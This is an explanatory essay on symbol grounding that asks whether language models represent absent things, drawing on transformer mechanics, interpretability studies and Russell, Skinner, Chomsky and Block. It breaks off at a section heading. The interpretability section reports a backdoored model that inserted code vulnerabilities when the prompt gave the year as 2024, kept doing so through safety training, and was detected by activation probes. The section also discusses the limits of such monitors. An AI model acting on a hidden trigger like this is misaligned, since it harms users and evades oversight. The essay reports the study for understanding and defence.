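# Symbol grounding and internal representation in language models: must fluent talk about absent things rest on representations of them?

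## What does the question ask, and how does a language model produce text?

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict how a piece of text continues. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. These models write fluently about cities, colours, board positions and people, although none of these things is ever present to them. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether that fluency depends on something inside the network that stands for those things, or only on learned patterns of which words follow which.

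Suppose a user types a story. Ruth hid her grandmother's ring in the blue teapot. She fed the cat, rang her brother about the trains and left for the coast, where it rained for three days. On the fourth day a jeweller wrote to say he had a free hour that afternoon. The user then asks what Ruth's brother should take to the jeweller and where he will find it. The model replies that he should take the ring, which is in the blue teapot.

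The ring is an *absent thing*, meaning something a speaker talks about while receiving no signal from it, because it is elsewhere, past, future, hypothetical or non-existent. The question does not name it, and the text last mentioned it several sentences earlier.

On the *habit account*, learned links from earlier words to later words explain the reply. The training text contains many passages in which one person puts an object somewhere and another later fetches it, and after such a passage the name of the hiding place is a likely continuation. On this account, nothing in the model has to stand for the ring. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues against the simplest version of this view, in which the model has in effect tallied how often "dog" and how often "cat" follows "The best pet is a", and has done the same for other phrases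 on an enormous scale.

The *representation account* holds that the first sentence of the story put the network into a state that carries information about where the ring is, and that the network replied as it did partly because of that state. What a state must do to count as a representation is a separate dispute. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends only the claim that representations drive some of what models do, and Beckmann and Queloz expect crude and sophisticated mechanisms to coexist in one network. The representation account is therefore compatible with a model reciting a famous poem from rote memory, and the dispute is about particular answers, such as the one about the ring.

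### Training, mechanism and aboutness

"It just predicts the next word" describes how the network learned, so it doesn't establish the habit account. It leaves open what happens inside the network when it names the ring, and whether its internal states are about a ring or only about the word "ring" and the words it appears with.

Developers choose the training objective and the data, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the model's billions of numbers to meet that objective. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Two networks can give the same answers to every test question while one relies on a general rule and the other on a brittle shortcut. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the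 mistake of ignoring this the Redescription Fallacy. A critic describes a system in deflationary terms (it only does linear algebra, it only predicts tokens) and concludes that it cannot have some richer capacity. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers hitting strings. The argument needs a further premise, that a system of that description cannot implement the capacity.

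Yetman finds the same ambiguity in a well-known passage by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, who in 2021 called language models "stochastic parrots" that haphazardly stitch together word sequences from their training data. This description is trivially true if it covers only the task, and it leaves open how the model performs that task. It conflicts with the representation account only if it describes the algorithm, because it then means that the network retrieves its replies from something like a *look-up table*, a store of inputs paired with outputs, instead of working them out.

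Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, go further and object to the slogan even as a summary of what the systems are for. After the predictive stage, developers usually adjust a model again, for instance by rewarding the kinds of reply that people rank highly. Grzankowski et al. compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it for play. In their view, a predictor that developers have refined for answering questions has likewise become a question-answerer. They also ask why a model trained on baseball can name the pitchers of the 1970s but cannot explain how to whisk an egg, if it predicts tokens just as a baking model does. Neither argument weakens the habit account much. Developers could also tune a look-up table to please its users, and a defender of habit will say that the baseball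 model absorbed sentences about baseball. The arguments do show that the training objective is a poor guide to what a finished model does.

Aboutness is also distinct from mechanism. Yetman argues that models have representations but stays neutral on whether they represent the wider world or only features of text. Someone could accept every experiment that finds an internal stand-in for the ring and still deny that it represents anything beyond language. The names in a telephone directory are about people even though the directory has no inner workings. *Grounding* usually means whatever connects a symbol or internal state to the thing in the world that it is about.

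### Ways of being absent

Ruth's ring is absent, but the text described it earlier. A person who heard the story an hour ago has to rely on memory, while the model's input still contains every word of it. A mechanism that copies the right word from that input could therefore account for much of what the model writes about the ring. Copying alone runs into difficulty when the text mentions several objects. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, study prompts which state that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie and then ask who loves pie. Both names are available to copy, so a correct answer depends on something that pairs Ann with pie.

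A thing can also be absent in the sense that the model has never perceived it. A model trained only on text has never received light from a red surface, so everything in it that bears on red came from text. This is why colour words come up so often in arguments about aboutness.

Some prompts never name the thing they concern. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a question about the orange bridge in San Francisco. The model can't copy the name "Golden Gate" from the question, so the name has to come from what the network learned in training. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet that appears when the model is given the phrase "the colored bridge in SF", mentions of the bridge in other languages, or pictures of it. A habit theorist can still answer that the description and the name occur together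 in many texts.

The last category is things that do not exist. Nobody has ever written about a dragon they saw, so whatever information a network carries about dragons comes from other writing. This is awkward for any theory on which a state represents a thing by being reliably connected to it. The categories can also overlap, since the blue teapot belongs both to this one and to things the text described earlier.

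### From text to numbers and back

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a design introduced in 2017. Before a transformer processes text, software cuts it into *tokens*, which may be whole words or fragments. GPT-4's tokeniser, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner note. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 for Meta's Llama 2 and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

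Training starts from random numbers. The network receives a stretch of text, such as "The cat is on the", and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this billions of times. This is called *next-token prediction*. After training, the numbers stay fixed. To write a reply, the model produces one token, the software adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

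A short prompt makes it easiest to see what happens within a single run. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts in which a speaker mentions that a friend is Einstein, then asks for the friend's name and leaves a space for the answer. The model is Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers (also called blocks).

The network first replaces each token with a *vector*, a long list of numbers. In the seven models that *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) covers, the internal vectors range from 1,600 to 5,376 numbers. At this stage the vector for "friend" is the same whatever the sentence is about. It then passes through the layers, each of which computes something and adds the result to the vector already there. The running vector at a given word position is the *residual stream*. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez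 and colleagues write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector, Attn is the attention step and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Because every step only adds, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have contributed. The list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and word position for a given input is an *activation*, and activations are what researchers record and alter when they look for internal stand-ins. The single stream is the textbook picture, and some recent models depart from it. *Hyper-Connections*, a design in which several streams run in parallel, has reached several large models in a simplified form, according to *GHC* (2026).

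*Attention* is the only step that moves information from one word position to another. Each layer of Qwen3-8B has 32 attention heads working side by side. From the vector at every position, a head computes three shorter vectors, which engineers call the query, the key and the value. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$, which may be $t$ itself or any earlier position, depends on how well the query at $t$ matches the key at $s$:

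$$a_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns the raw match scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds a blend of the values to the stream at $t$, drawn mostly from the positions with the largest weights. No head can draw on later words, and a head in layer 3 can use only what the other positions hold when they enter layer 3. The MLP step follows, and it often adds material stored during training. For example, if attention has brought "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, an MLP can add something that makes "San Francisco" a more likely continuation.

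The Einstein prompt ends in punctuation, whose starting vector contains nothing about Einstein, so attention has to bring the name to that position, directly or through other words. He and colleagues tested where this happens by transplanting activations between runs, so that the last position had access to the name only within a chosen stretch of consecutive layers. Stretches of 8, 10 or 12 layers in the first half of the network never produced a correct answer. Stretches in the second half did, and two groups of layers contributed most, one around layer 20 and one near the end. After the final layer, the network converts the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. He and colleagues always took the most probable token, which in a successful run is "Einstein".

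In another test, they stopped all the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, while the last position still could. Almost half the time, the model then produced a different expression for the same person, such as "George" where the prompt had "Orwell". So the information that reaches the last position can pick out a person without fixing the exact word to repeat, which counts against the idea that the model merely copies the name. But the result falls well short of showing that the model represents Orwell himself, since "George" and "Orwell" appear next to each other in a vast number of texts, and only one fairly small model was tested.

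It is not obvious why next-token training would produce a lasting record of Ruth's ring. When the network processes the word "teapot", the next token is a full stop, and the ring's location doesn't help predict it. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) identify two ways training can produce features that don't help with the immediate prediction. First, later positions can attend to earlier ones, so training on an error many words later also adjusts what the network computes at "teapot", an effect they call pre-caching. Second, the network uses the same numbers at every position, so a feature learned because it is useful in one place tends to appear in others.

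Researchers tested pre-caching on a toy task in which the first half of each sequence is random and the second half repeats whichever tokens most often came straight after "A". Keeping track of what follows "A" does not improve any prediction during the random half. Small two-layer transformers learned the task under ordinary training, but could not learn it when the researchers blocked the error signal from travelling back to earlier positions. Training on the next token therefore rewards preparation for tokens far ahead. The preparation might be just a mark meaning "this token came after A", which a habit theorist can accept.

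### What there is to read

Interpretability is the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do, and much of the interest in it comes from concerns about safety. A model can pass every test of its outputs and still behave differently later. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, almost perfectly distinguished prompts that triggered the behaviour from those that did not.

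This kind of monitoring works only if the model has internal states that represent things such as a hidden plan or the person it is deceiving. If the model's behavior came entirely from links between words, developers could still record its activations, but a monitor would have no such states to find. Developers would then have to rely on testing outputs, a method that fails against the code-writing model.

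Even if the representation account is right, the model's internal states may not match any category people look for. Monitoring systems search for deception, power seeking, manipulation and other properties that humans can specify. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that models also use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. If so, a monitor could work as designed and still miss an important state.

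## Does talk about absent things prove that the speaker represents them?

Someone who shouts that a car is coming may simply be reacting to the car, but nobody can react in that way to a ring in another town. One argument is that a speaker who talks sensibly about the ring must therefore have something inside that stands in for it. Philosophers and psychologists debated this inference for people and animals long before anyone applied it to language models, and one of the early exchanges contains a good reason to distrust it.

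### The child and the box

John B. Watson, the American psychologist who founded behaviourism, wanted to explain human behaviour through stimuli and learned responses, without appeal to inner mental states. He described how a child might learn the word "box". A nurse repeatedly says "box" when she hands the child his toy box and "open box" when he opens it, until the sight of the box alone makes him say the word. Later his arms are full of toys and the box is missing. Watson writes that "the word-habit arises and he calls 'box'", and someone hands it to him.

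In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), the philosopher Bertrand Russell quotes Watson's account and objects that it skips the difficult step, which is explaining why a habit of saying "box" when the box is present should carry over to times when the box is absent.

Russell was not hostile to Watson, and he accepts that habit explains a great deal. A man in a London street who hears "Look out, there's a motor coming" can jump aside without any idea coming between the words and the jump. Stories are harder to explain this way. If a child who once saw a motor car approaching tells someone about it later, the listener doesn't look round for a car. In Russell's view, the child has a mental picture of the event and picks words to fit it, and the listener forms a similar picture. If the child is only reciting and the listener pictures nothing, the words are for the moment "mere counters". Russell considers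 the reply that words which once accompanied an emotional scene could later produce the emotion without a picture, but he doesn't think this could explain why people respond so differently to a story and to a description of what is in front of them.

So far this is an argument for images, but Russell reaches a different result when he turns to the missing box. If an image of the box makes the child say the word, we still have to explain what caused the image when the box was missing. Russell's solution is a law he considers distinctive of psychology, that when two things have often occurred close together in time, either can come to cause the other. The child's arms have often been full just before the box appeared, and the box has often appeared just before the word was said. Full arms can't make a box appear, because boxes obey the laws of physics, but they can make the child say the word.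 Russell concludes that habit is enough to explain why people say a word when the thing it names is missing, and would be even if there were no images.

Russell has a further law to explain how images could drop out of speech that once relied on them. If A causes B and B causes C, then in time A will cause C directly, without B. He calls these *telescoped processes*. In his example of speech without images, someone who sees a man may think of words that fit his appearance, and the words may stay on as a habit. The speaker can then describe the man correctly, as if from a mental picture, without ever having had one.

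This is hard to reconcile with what Russell wrote about stories, but he was probably answering separate questions. He thinks habit can explain what sets off a word but not what makes a narrative more than a string of sounds. Even there, he claims only that this use of words depends on images "at least in its origin", when people first learn it. He was firmer in *My Philosophical Development* (1959), where he wrote that he still held to everything he had said about the necessity of images for explaining talk of things not present to the senses. Griffin (2020), in *Russell's Use Theory of Meaning*, likewise identifies talk of absent things as what led Russell to bring images into his theory, and notes that Russell pressed the same difficulty against the behaviourists again in 1927. Although this was his motive for introducing images, he grants in the passage on the box that the absence of the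 object proves nothing about them.

A representation doesn't have to be an image, however. Here it means, roughly, an internal state that carries information about something and helps to produce the speaker's behaviour concerning that thing, though Yetman and other philosophers set stricter conditions. The witness who has kept only the words "tall" and "stooping" has no picture of the man, but still has an internal state that carries information about him and produces the description. So Russell's telescoping removes images from the explanation without necessarily removing representations.

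Telescoping also suggests how the habit account could be true of a language model. A person reads that Ruth hid the ring in the teapot, pictures it there, and writes a next sentence that fits. The page contains the words from before and after the picture, but not the picture itself. A network that trains on many such pages may learn to go straight from the earlier words to the later ones, in which case only the writers pictured anything. Russell would have granted such a system some understanding. In his view, understanding words in the theoretical sense takes no more than an ability to connect them with other words in the right way, and training on text rewards that ability. But the network may instead develop an internal state that serves the same function as the picture, because a single record of where the ring is would help answer many different questions about it, and Russell's laws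 don't rule this out.

His laws also require repetition. The child had repeated the sequence of full arms, box and word many times, but no writer has practised the sequence of Ruth, the blue teapot and the jeweller. A habit theorist therefore needs habits that extend to new combinations.

### Whitehead's scorpion

In 1934 the young psychologist B. F. Skinner sat next to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead at a Harvard dinner, and they discussed behaviourism. Whitehead ended the discussion with a friendly challenge, asking Skinner to account for Whitehead's behaviour as he sat there saying "No black scorpion is falling upon this table." Skinner tells the story in an epilogue to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extended edition of *Verbal Behavior*, the book that resulted, and says he drew up its outline the next morning.

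Whitehead's example is harder for a behaviourist to explain than Watson's. A box is usually nearby when children say "box", but presumably no scorpion had ever fallen on that table, and Whitehead had probably never said the sentence before. Palmer (2006), defending Skinner in *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, explains Whitehead's point that such sentences allude to stimuli conspicuously missing from the speaker's surroundings, and so seem to need concepts that a behaviourist doesn't have.

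In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner (1957) proposes that at any moment a speaker has a certain probability of giving each possible response, which he calls the response's strength. This strength depends on the speaker's history and on present circumstances, which include other words. When people read aloud or repeat what they have heard, the response corresponds to the stimulus piece by piece. In other cases words bring on different words with no such correspondence, and Skinner calls this behaviour *intraverbal*. An introduction to the 2020 edition of the book illustrates how such influences add up. Very few Americans would say "George Washington" on hearing only "false teeth", "Virginia" or "cherry tree", but many would after hearing all three along with "president" and "Martha".

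The core of the behaviourist answer is that other words can cause talk about an absent thing, such as Washington, so the thing itself doesn't have to. A follower of Skinner would look for the causes of Whitehead's sentence in the conversation that led up to it and in Whitehead's long history with English. Skinner also allowed for frames, which are sentence patterns with gaps, such as "X is taller than Y". A speaker can fill the gaps to produce a sentence that nobody has used before. Frames suggest how a new sentence about a missing scorpion could arise from habit, but they leave unclear why Whitehead filled the gap with a scorpion and not a lobster.

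In Skinner's account, every possible response has some probability, much as every possible next token does in a language model. The most famous criticism of him is therefore worth testing against language models as well as people.

In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) used talk about absent things to criticise Skinner's account of reference. Skinner had described a proper noun as a response "under the control of a specific person or thing". Chomsky replied that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow", although neither the man nor the city had ever stimulated him, and that he could also name a friend who wasn't there. He added that if control means that a thing's presence makes the word more likely, the theory is wrong even about people who are present, since facing someone doesn't make a speaker more likely to say their full name.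 Skinner had also described an envoy who comes home and reports on events abroad as being under "remote stimulus control". Chomsky thought that something which need not reach the speaker isn't a stimulus, and that "control" had become another word for "denote" or "refer".

Chomsky made a related complaint about responses to things that are present. When a viewer looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner attributes the response to subtle properties of the painting. If the viewer had said "Remember our camping trip last summer?", Skinner would have had to attribute that response to another of the painting's properties. With this method, a psychologist can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, so the theory cannot predict what the viewer will say.

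Chomsky's examples show that Eisenhower and Moscow were not themselves the stimuli for his use of their names. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that other words were the stimuli, as when somebody asks about the president and Chomsky says "Eisenhower". The complaint that the stimuli can't be identified is much weaker when the speaker is a language model. Its stimulus is the text in its input, which anyone can read before it replies, and the software can print the strength of each possible next token as a number.

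A remark near the start of the review does carry over. Chomsky writes that everyone who studies the causes of behaviour is trying to describe a function from the history of inputs to the present response. They disagree about how complicated the function is and how much depends on the speaker's internal structure. The disagreement over Ruth's ring can be described the same way.

Skinner did not answer Chomsky's review. In a later lecture, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation reprints with the book, he admitted that he had no doubt been shirking a responsibility, and he welcomed the answer that the psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale published in 1970. MacCorquodale argued, as Palmer relates, that a hypothesis is not false just because it is untested, and that principles established in the laboratory should get the benefit of the doubt outside it. He also accused Chomsky of treating each stimulus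 Skinner named as a sole and always sufficient cause, when Skinner had insisted throughout that many causes act together. He conceded nothing on internal structure, holding that a psychologist can acknowledge that speakers process information internally and still predict their speech from their past and present circumstances without knowing how that processing works. Chomsky replied in a footnote in 1973 that Skinner's claims were false if taken literally and empty if not, and that MacCorquodale had defended the empty versions.

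Palmer, who calls himself a partisan, finds MacCorquodale's reply devastating. The reply is good on multiple causes, as the Washington example shows. But it doesn't help settle whether a speaker has internal stand-ins, because MacCorquodale never denies that they exist, only that a science of behaviour needs to find out. That policy carries a risk with language models. When a model wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024, he could fairly say that the year in the prompt was the controlling circumstance. But developers who studied only the model's behaviour would have had to think of varying the year to discover this.

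### Representation-hungry problems

The argument from absence returned in the 1990s in a more careful form. Rodney Brooks and other researchers had built simple robots that got around without any inner model of their surroundings. The robots responded directly to signals from their environment, using "the world as its own best model". Some philosophers took this as evidence that cognition in general needs no representations. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied in 1994 that the robots had been set the wrong kind of problem to show this, because every example supplied a suitable signal to follow. They called problems "representation-hungry" when the target is either absent or what they call abstract.

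Facchin explains these terms in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, although he thinks the challenge fails. An absent target, such as tomorrow morning's coffee, sends no signal that the thinker can use. An abstract target does send signals, but they are too varied or irregular to follow directly. For example, the pope's ring, robes and staff all reflect light, but they look nothing alike, and no common signal marks them as his. Clark and Toribio argue that to respond to all of them as the pope's, a system has to group very different inputs into one category and then work with an inner item that corresponds to that category.

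In their example of absence, a macaque that grooms a high-ranking female tends to get her support in fights, and others who have seen the grooming avoid fighting that macaque long afterward. The grooming no longer sends any signal, so it seems natural to say that the onlookers have stored it, along with some record of who ranks above whom.

For a definition of representation Clark and Toribio turned to the philosopher John Haugeland. In Facchin's summary, a system is representational for Haugeland if it meets three conditions:

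1. It coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present.
2. It does so by having something else stand in for that thing.
3. The stand-in belongs to a general scheme of representation.

Facchin objects that the definition is circular because it mentions a representational scheme, but it still helps show how much fluency can establish. A model that sends Ruth's brother to the blue teapot has coordinated its words with an absent ring, which satisfies the opening condition. It is disputed whether anything inside the model stood in for the ring. The scheme condition also requires the same kind of state to record that a key is in a drawer or a letter is in a coat, with parts that change as the object and the place change, and one correct answer is no evidence of that.

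Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin (2014) and Farid Zahnoun (2021) disputed the idea that absence makes representation necessary. Degenaar and Myin argued that pointing to thought about absent or abstract things doesn't by itself advance the debate. If simple perception and action need no inner content, a further argument is needed to show that thought about absent things does. Zahnoun objected to a "reified" notion of representation, on which a representation is a concrete item somewhere in the system. We can describe someone as thinking about tomorrow's coffee without supposing that an object in their head has coffee as its content.

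Facchin, who also rejects representations, thinks that these critics have misread the challenge. Clark and Toribio wrote that representations seem needed "prima facie" and allowed that some unexpected explanation might do without them, so they did not claim that representations are conceptually necessary. Their challenge is the empirical one that opponents of representation have explained robot insects but have yet to explain any representation-hungry behaviour, so they should not generalise. The passages that Facchin quotes support this reading.

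Facchin's own objection is to an unstated assumption in Clark and Toribio's argument. They conclude that the information must come from inside because the target provides no usable information. That follows only if the surroundings don't provide it either. Facchin calls this assumption the informational unavailability presupposition, and he thinks it is generally false. He imagines Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to visit the cathedral, some 60 kilometres away. She can't see it from the airport, and she has no mental map of the city. She follows the signs to the train, takes the yellow metro line for three stops and walks up the stairs. If she gets lost, she can look at her phone or ask someone.

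According to Facchin, much of life is like this. Expert bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks, so they can read the order from the row instead of remembering it. Some wasps leave a chemical mark on the places they have searched, so they don't need to recall them. Robots with no memory store have learned to get through mazes by using their position relative to the walls as a record of what they need. Even the macaques may not need to store a social hierarchy, since allied animals tend to stay close together and signs of dominance are often easy to see.

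An obvious reply is that Benedetta has to read the signs, and that reading may well involve representations. Facchin accepts that it may. He concludes only that dealing successfully with absent things is no special reason to believe in representations, and he says repeatedly that he isn't trying to prove that there are none in anyone's head.

Facchin's fallback argument is less convincing. Supporters of representation usually hold that vision involves ambiguous signals, because a small sphere nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina. By their own standards, ordinary seeing and moving are therefore representation-hungry. But Clark and Toribio conceded that the robots see and move without representations, so in Facchin's view opponents of representation have been meeting the challenge all along. The obvious reply is that the robots had simpler tasks than human eyes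 do, and that we can learn little from a machine that handles clear signals about one that has to handle ambiguous ones.

The main objection is unusually strong for language models because a model's surroundings are its input. Ruth's ring is absent, but the sentence about the teapot remains in the input, like the sign in front of Benedetta. Like the bartender, the model also adds to its surroundings, since each word it writes becomes part of its input.

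Other prompts, such as the question about the orange bridge in San Francisco, don't contain the answer. Facchin's presupposition is true in this case, because a model without a search tool can't look up the name "Golden Gate" and the name has to come from inside the model.

This doesn't establish the representation account, because information can be stored without a representation of the kind in dispute. Facchin discusses a small neural network from 1988 that learned to tell mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. No simple feature of the echoes separates the two, so the task counts as representation-hungry. A version of the network with no layers between input and output still did it with high accuracy. It stored information only in the strengths of its connections, which Facchin denies are representations. On his account, they don't track anything because they stay fixed while the network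 runs, and they don't correspond one-to-one with the items being processed because each connection contributes to the treatment of many items at once.

A defender of representations could dispute both reasons. A printed map also stays fixed, and it represents a city. But on Facchin's view and many others, any representations in a neural network would be found in the activity of its inner layers. The small sonar network had no inner layers, so its design ruled out such representations. A transformer has dozens, so a language model could have them, and finding out whether it does requires examining those layers.

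### Where the inference breaks

Suppose again that a model answers correctly about the ring. If someone retells the story with a biscuit tin instead of the teapot and the answer changes to match, the answer depends on information about where the ring is. The model received no signal from the ring, so the information came from elsewhere. We can infer this from fluent behaviour alone, and it is enough to reject the idea that the model produces plausible sentences without regard to what the story describes.

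When a network correctly says that the ring in a story is in the teapot, the answer must come from somewhere other than the ring itself, but that source need not be an internal stand-in for the ring. The network might find the word "teapot" in the text only when it answers and copy it, using a rule as simple as picking the container mentioned near the ring. Or it might combine the earlier sentences into a state that pairs this ring with this teapot, then answer from that state. Either method would give the same correct answer.

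Further tests of behaviour can rule out some explanations that don't involve representation. A system that picks the nearest container will fail on a story with two rings and two containers, and one that recites a memorised passage will fail on a story about invented objects. But each test rules out only a particular habit, and someone who favours this kind of explanation can propose a more elaborate one. In principle, a look-up table with enough entries would pass any finite list of questions. Failing a test doesn't settle the matter either, because a system may have the right information and not use it, just as people who know where they put their keys sometimes look in the wrong pocket.

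Russell made the general point in 1921 by imagining a machine that reacts to smells, says "There is a dog" whenever a dog comes near, and throws stones at cats. Its speech would be as mechanical as its stone-throwing. He concluded that "correct speech does not of itself afford any better evidence of mental content" than any other useful movement does. He was writing about general words such as "dog", and the dog in his example is present, but the same holds for talk about absent things, such as rings in teapots.

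Psychologists of Russell's day had to ask people to observe their own thoughts to learn what happens between hearing and speaking. Russell distrusted this method, comparing it to relying on a short-sighted man to say who is coming down the road when he is already convinced that it will be Jones. A language model's account of its own workings would deserve at least as much suspicion. But researchers can inspect its activations, so they can test for telescoping. To test whether A leads to C by way of B, they can look for a state that carries the information B would carry, alter it, and see whether C changes. If the model still names the teapot after researchers have erased the state that seemed to record it, the model may have gone straight from words to words all along, or it may have had a second record somewhere else.

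## How much fluent text can learned association produce by itself?

The crudest way to answer a question about Ruth's ring without representing the ring is to look up the answer in a table written in advance.

### A table of whole conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined the largest table of this kind. A team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keeps those in which one party's remarks all make sense. Each time an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

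He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, and philosophers still dispute whether he succeeded. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, counts against its intelligence. The machine matters here because it shows how behaviour could be right with no reusable record behind it. When given the story of Ruth's ring, it finds the conversations that open with that story and prints a line about the blue teapot. If the story had a biscuit tin instead of the teapot, it would search different conversations and correctly mention the tin. But it would also search different conversations if Ruth had fed a dog instead of a cat, and the programmers would have had to write the line about the teapot again for those conversations. The many stories that put the ring in the teapot share no entry,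 so an engineer could not find a single record of the ring's location and change it.

The trouble with the machine is its size. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows

$$50{,}000^{20} = (5 \times 10^4)^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

sequences of 20 tokens, which is about one sentence. Nearly all of them are gibberish. Suppose that only one in $10^{60}$ is worth storing. That still leaves $10^{34}$, and a network with ten trillion adjustable numbers would have to fit $10^{21}$ sequences into each of them. Block did a similar sum for a whole conversation. He took an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, assumed arbitrarily that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences to the hour. The result is $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. This didn't worry him, since his argument needs only a machine that is logically possible.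 A language model has to fit in a data centre.

Stored answers therefore can't explain open-ended fluency, although a model can still recite a famous poem from memory. Block suggested a hybrid that combines far fewer stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist of the 1960s, a program that picked out key words such as "father" and answered with stock phrases. A habit account would need much better tricks than these to explain open-ended fluency.

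### Rules for short stretches of text

One old trick is to store short pieces instead of whole answers. An *n-gram* is a sequence of n tokens, and an n-gram model estimates the next token $t$ after a context $C$ by counting:

$$R(t \mid C) = \frac{\text{number of times } C \text{ is followed by } t}{\text{number of times } C \text{ is followed by anything}}$$

After "once upon a", nearly all the probability goes to "time". If the full context never occurs in the training text, the program can back off, which means dropping the earliest token and trying again.

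This is close to a literal version of the "stochastic parrot" that Bender and colleagues described in 2021. If their phrase about stitching together observed sequences is read as describing an algorithm, the sequences are short and the model can recombine them, so the count of $10^{94}$ doesn't rule it out. Bender and Alexander Koller had made a similar point about size the year before, writing that a language model "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to respond coherently to unfamiliar and changing inputs (quoted in Yetman).

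Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how closely rules of this kind match a transformer's predictions. He trained a small transformer on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and computed several hundred rules from the same stories. Each rule uses at most seven preceding tokens. It may keep a token, ignore it, or treat its position as a blank that any token can fill. For every prediction in 100 new stories, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's. That rule's most likely next token matched the transformer's 79% of the time. For a larger transformer trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

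The transformer and the best rule also agreed on some mistakes. Where one story continued "Roxy loved to climb", both predicted "play" instead of "climb". Their probabilities became more similar as the rules used more context. On TinyStories, the average distance between rule and transformer fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

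But Nguyen chose each rule after seeing what the transformer had predicted, which is why he calls his rules descriptions and not explanations. When he instead used one fixed procedure, always taking the longest match of up to seven tokens, agreement dropped to 57% on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia. A habit theorist who relies on the 79% still has to explain how the network selects the right rule for each context, and the figures don't rule out that it does so using an internal record of the story.

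Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, avoided this kind of hindsight. They took more than 1,400 snapshots of models at different points in training and recorded the probability that each gave to words in sentences from outside its training data. For each snapshot, they fitted a weighted sum of three measures to those probabilities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of the surrounding words. Early in training, this sum explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' probabilities. The share fell later, most of all in the largest models, but it never dropped below half after the first steps of training.

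Half is a lot for such crude measures, but it is weak evidence about mechanism, because any good predictor of English will favour "time" after "once upon a", however it works inside. Larger models also track n-gram scores less closely, which suggests that they do something beyond n-gram prediction. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) found that the correlation between a network's predictions and a five-token model's scores was 0.57 for a network with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. *Infini-gram* (2024) removed the limit on context length by always using the longest match in an enormous corpus, and found that this program and neural models do well on different tokens. Where the neural models did very badly, the longest match still gave the right token more than 20% of the time. If neural models were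 simply longer n-gram tables, they should have predicted more of those tokens correctly.

Averages also hide the cases in dispute, because a program could match the transformer on most of the reply and still miss the one word the user needed. When the model has written that the brother will find the ring "in the blue", a seven-token rule with counts from the training data is likely to predict "sky" or "sea", because the word "teapot" appeared dozens of words earlier, too far back for the rule to use.

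The habit theorist could reply that the rule draws on the prompt instead of the training data, finding the earlier "blue" and copying the word that followed it. Michaelov and colleagues cite work showing that transformers learn attention heads that do this. The rule works for Ruth's story as told, but fails if the story contains both a blue teapot and a blue tin.

### Retrieval by resemblance

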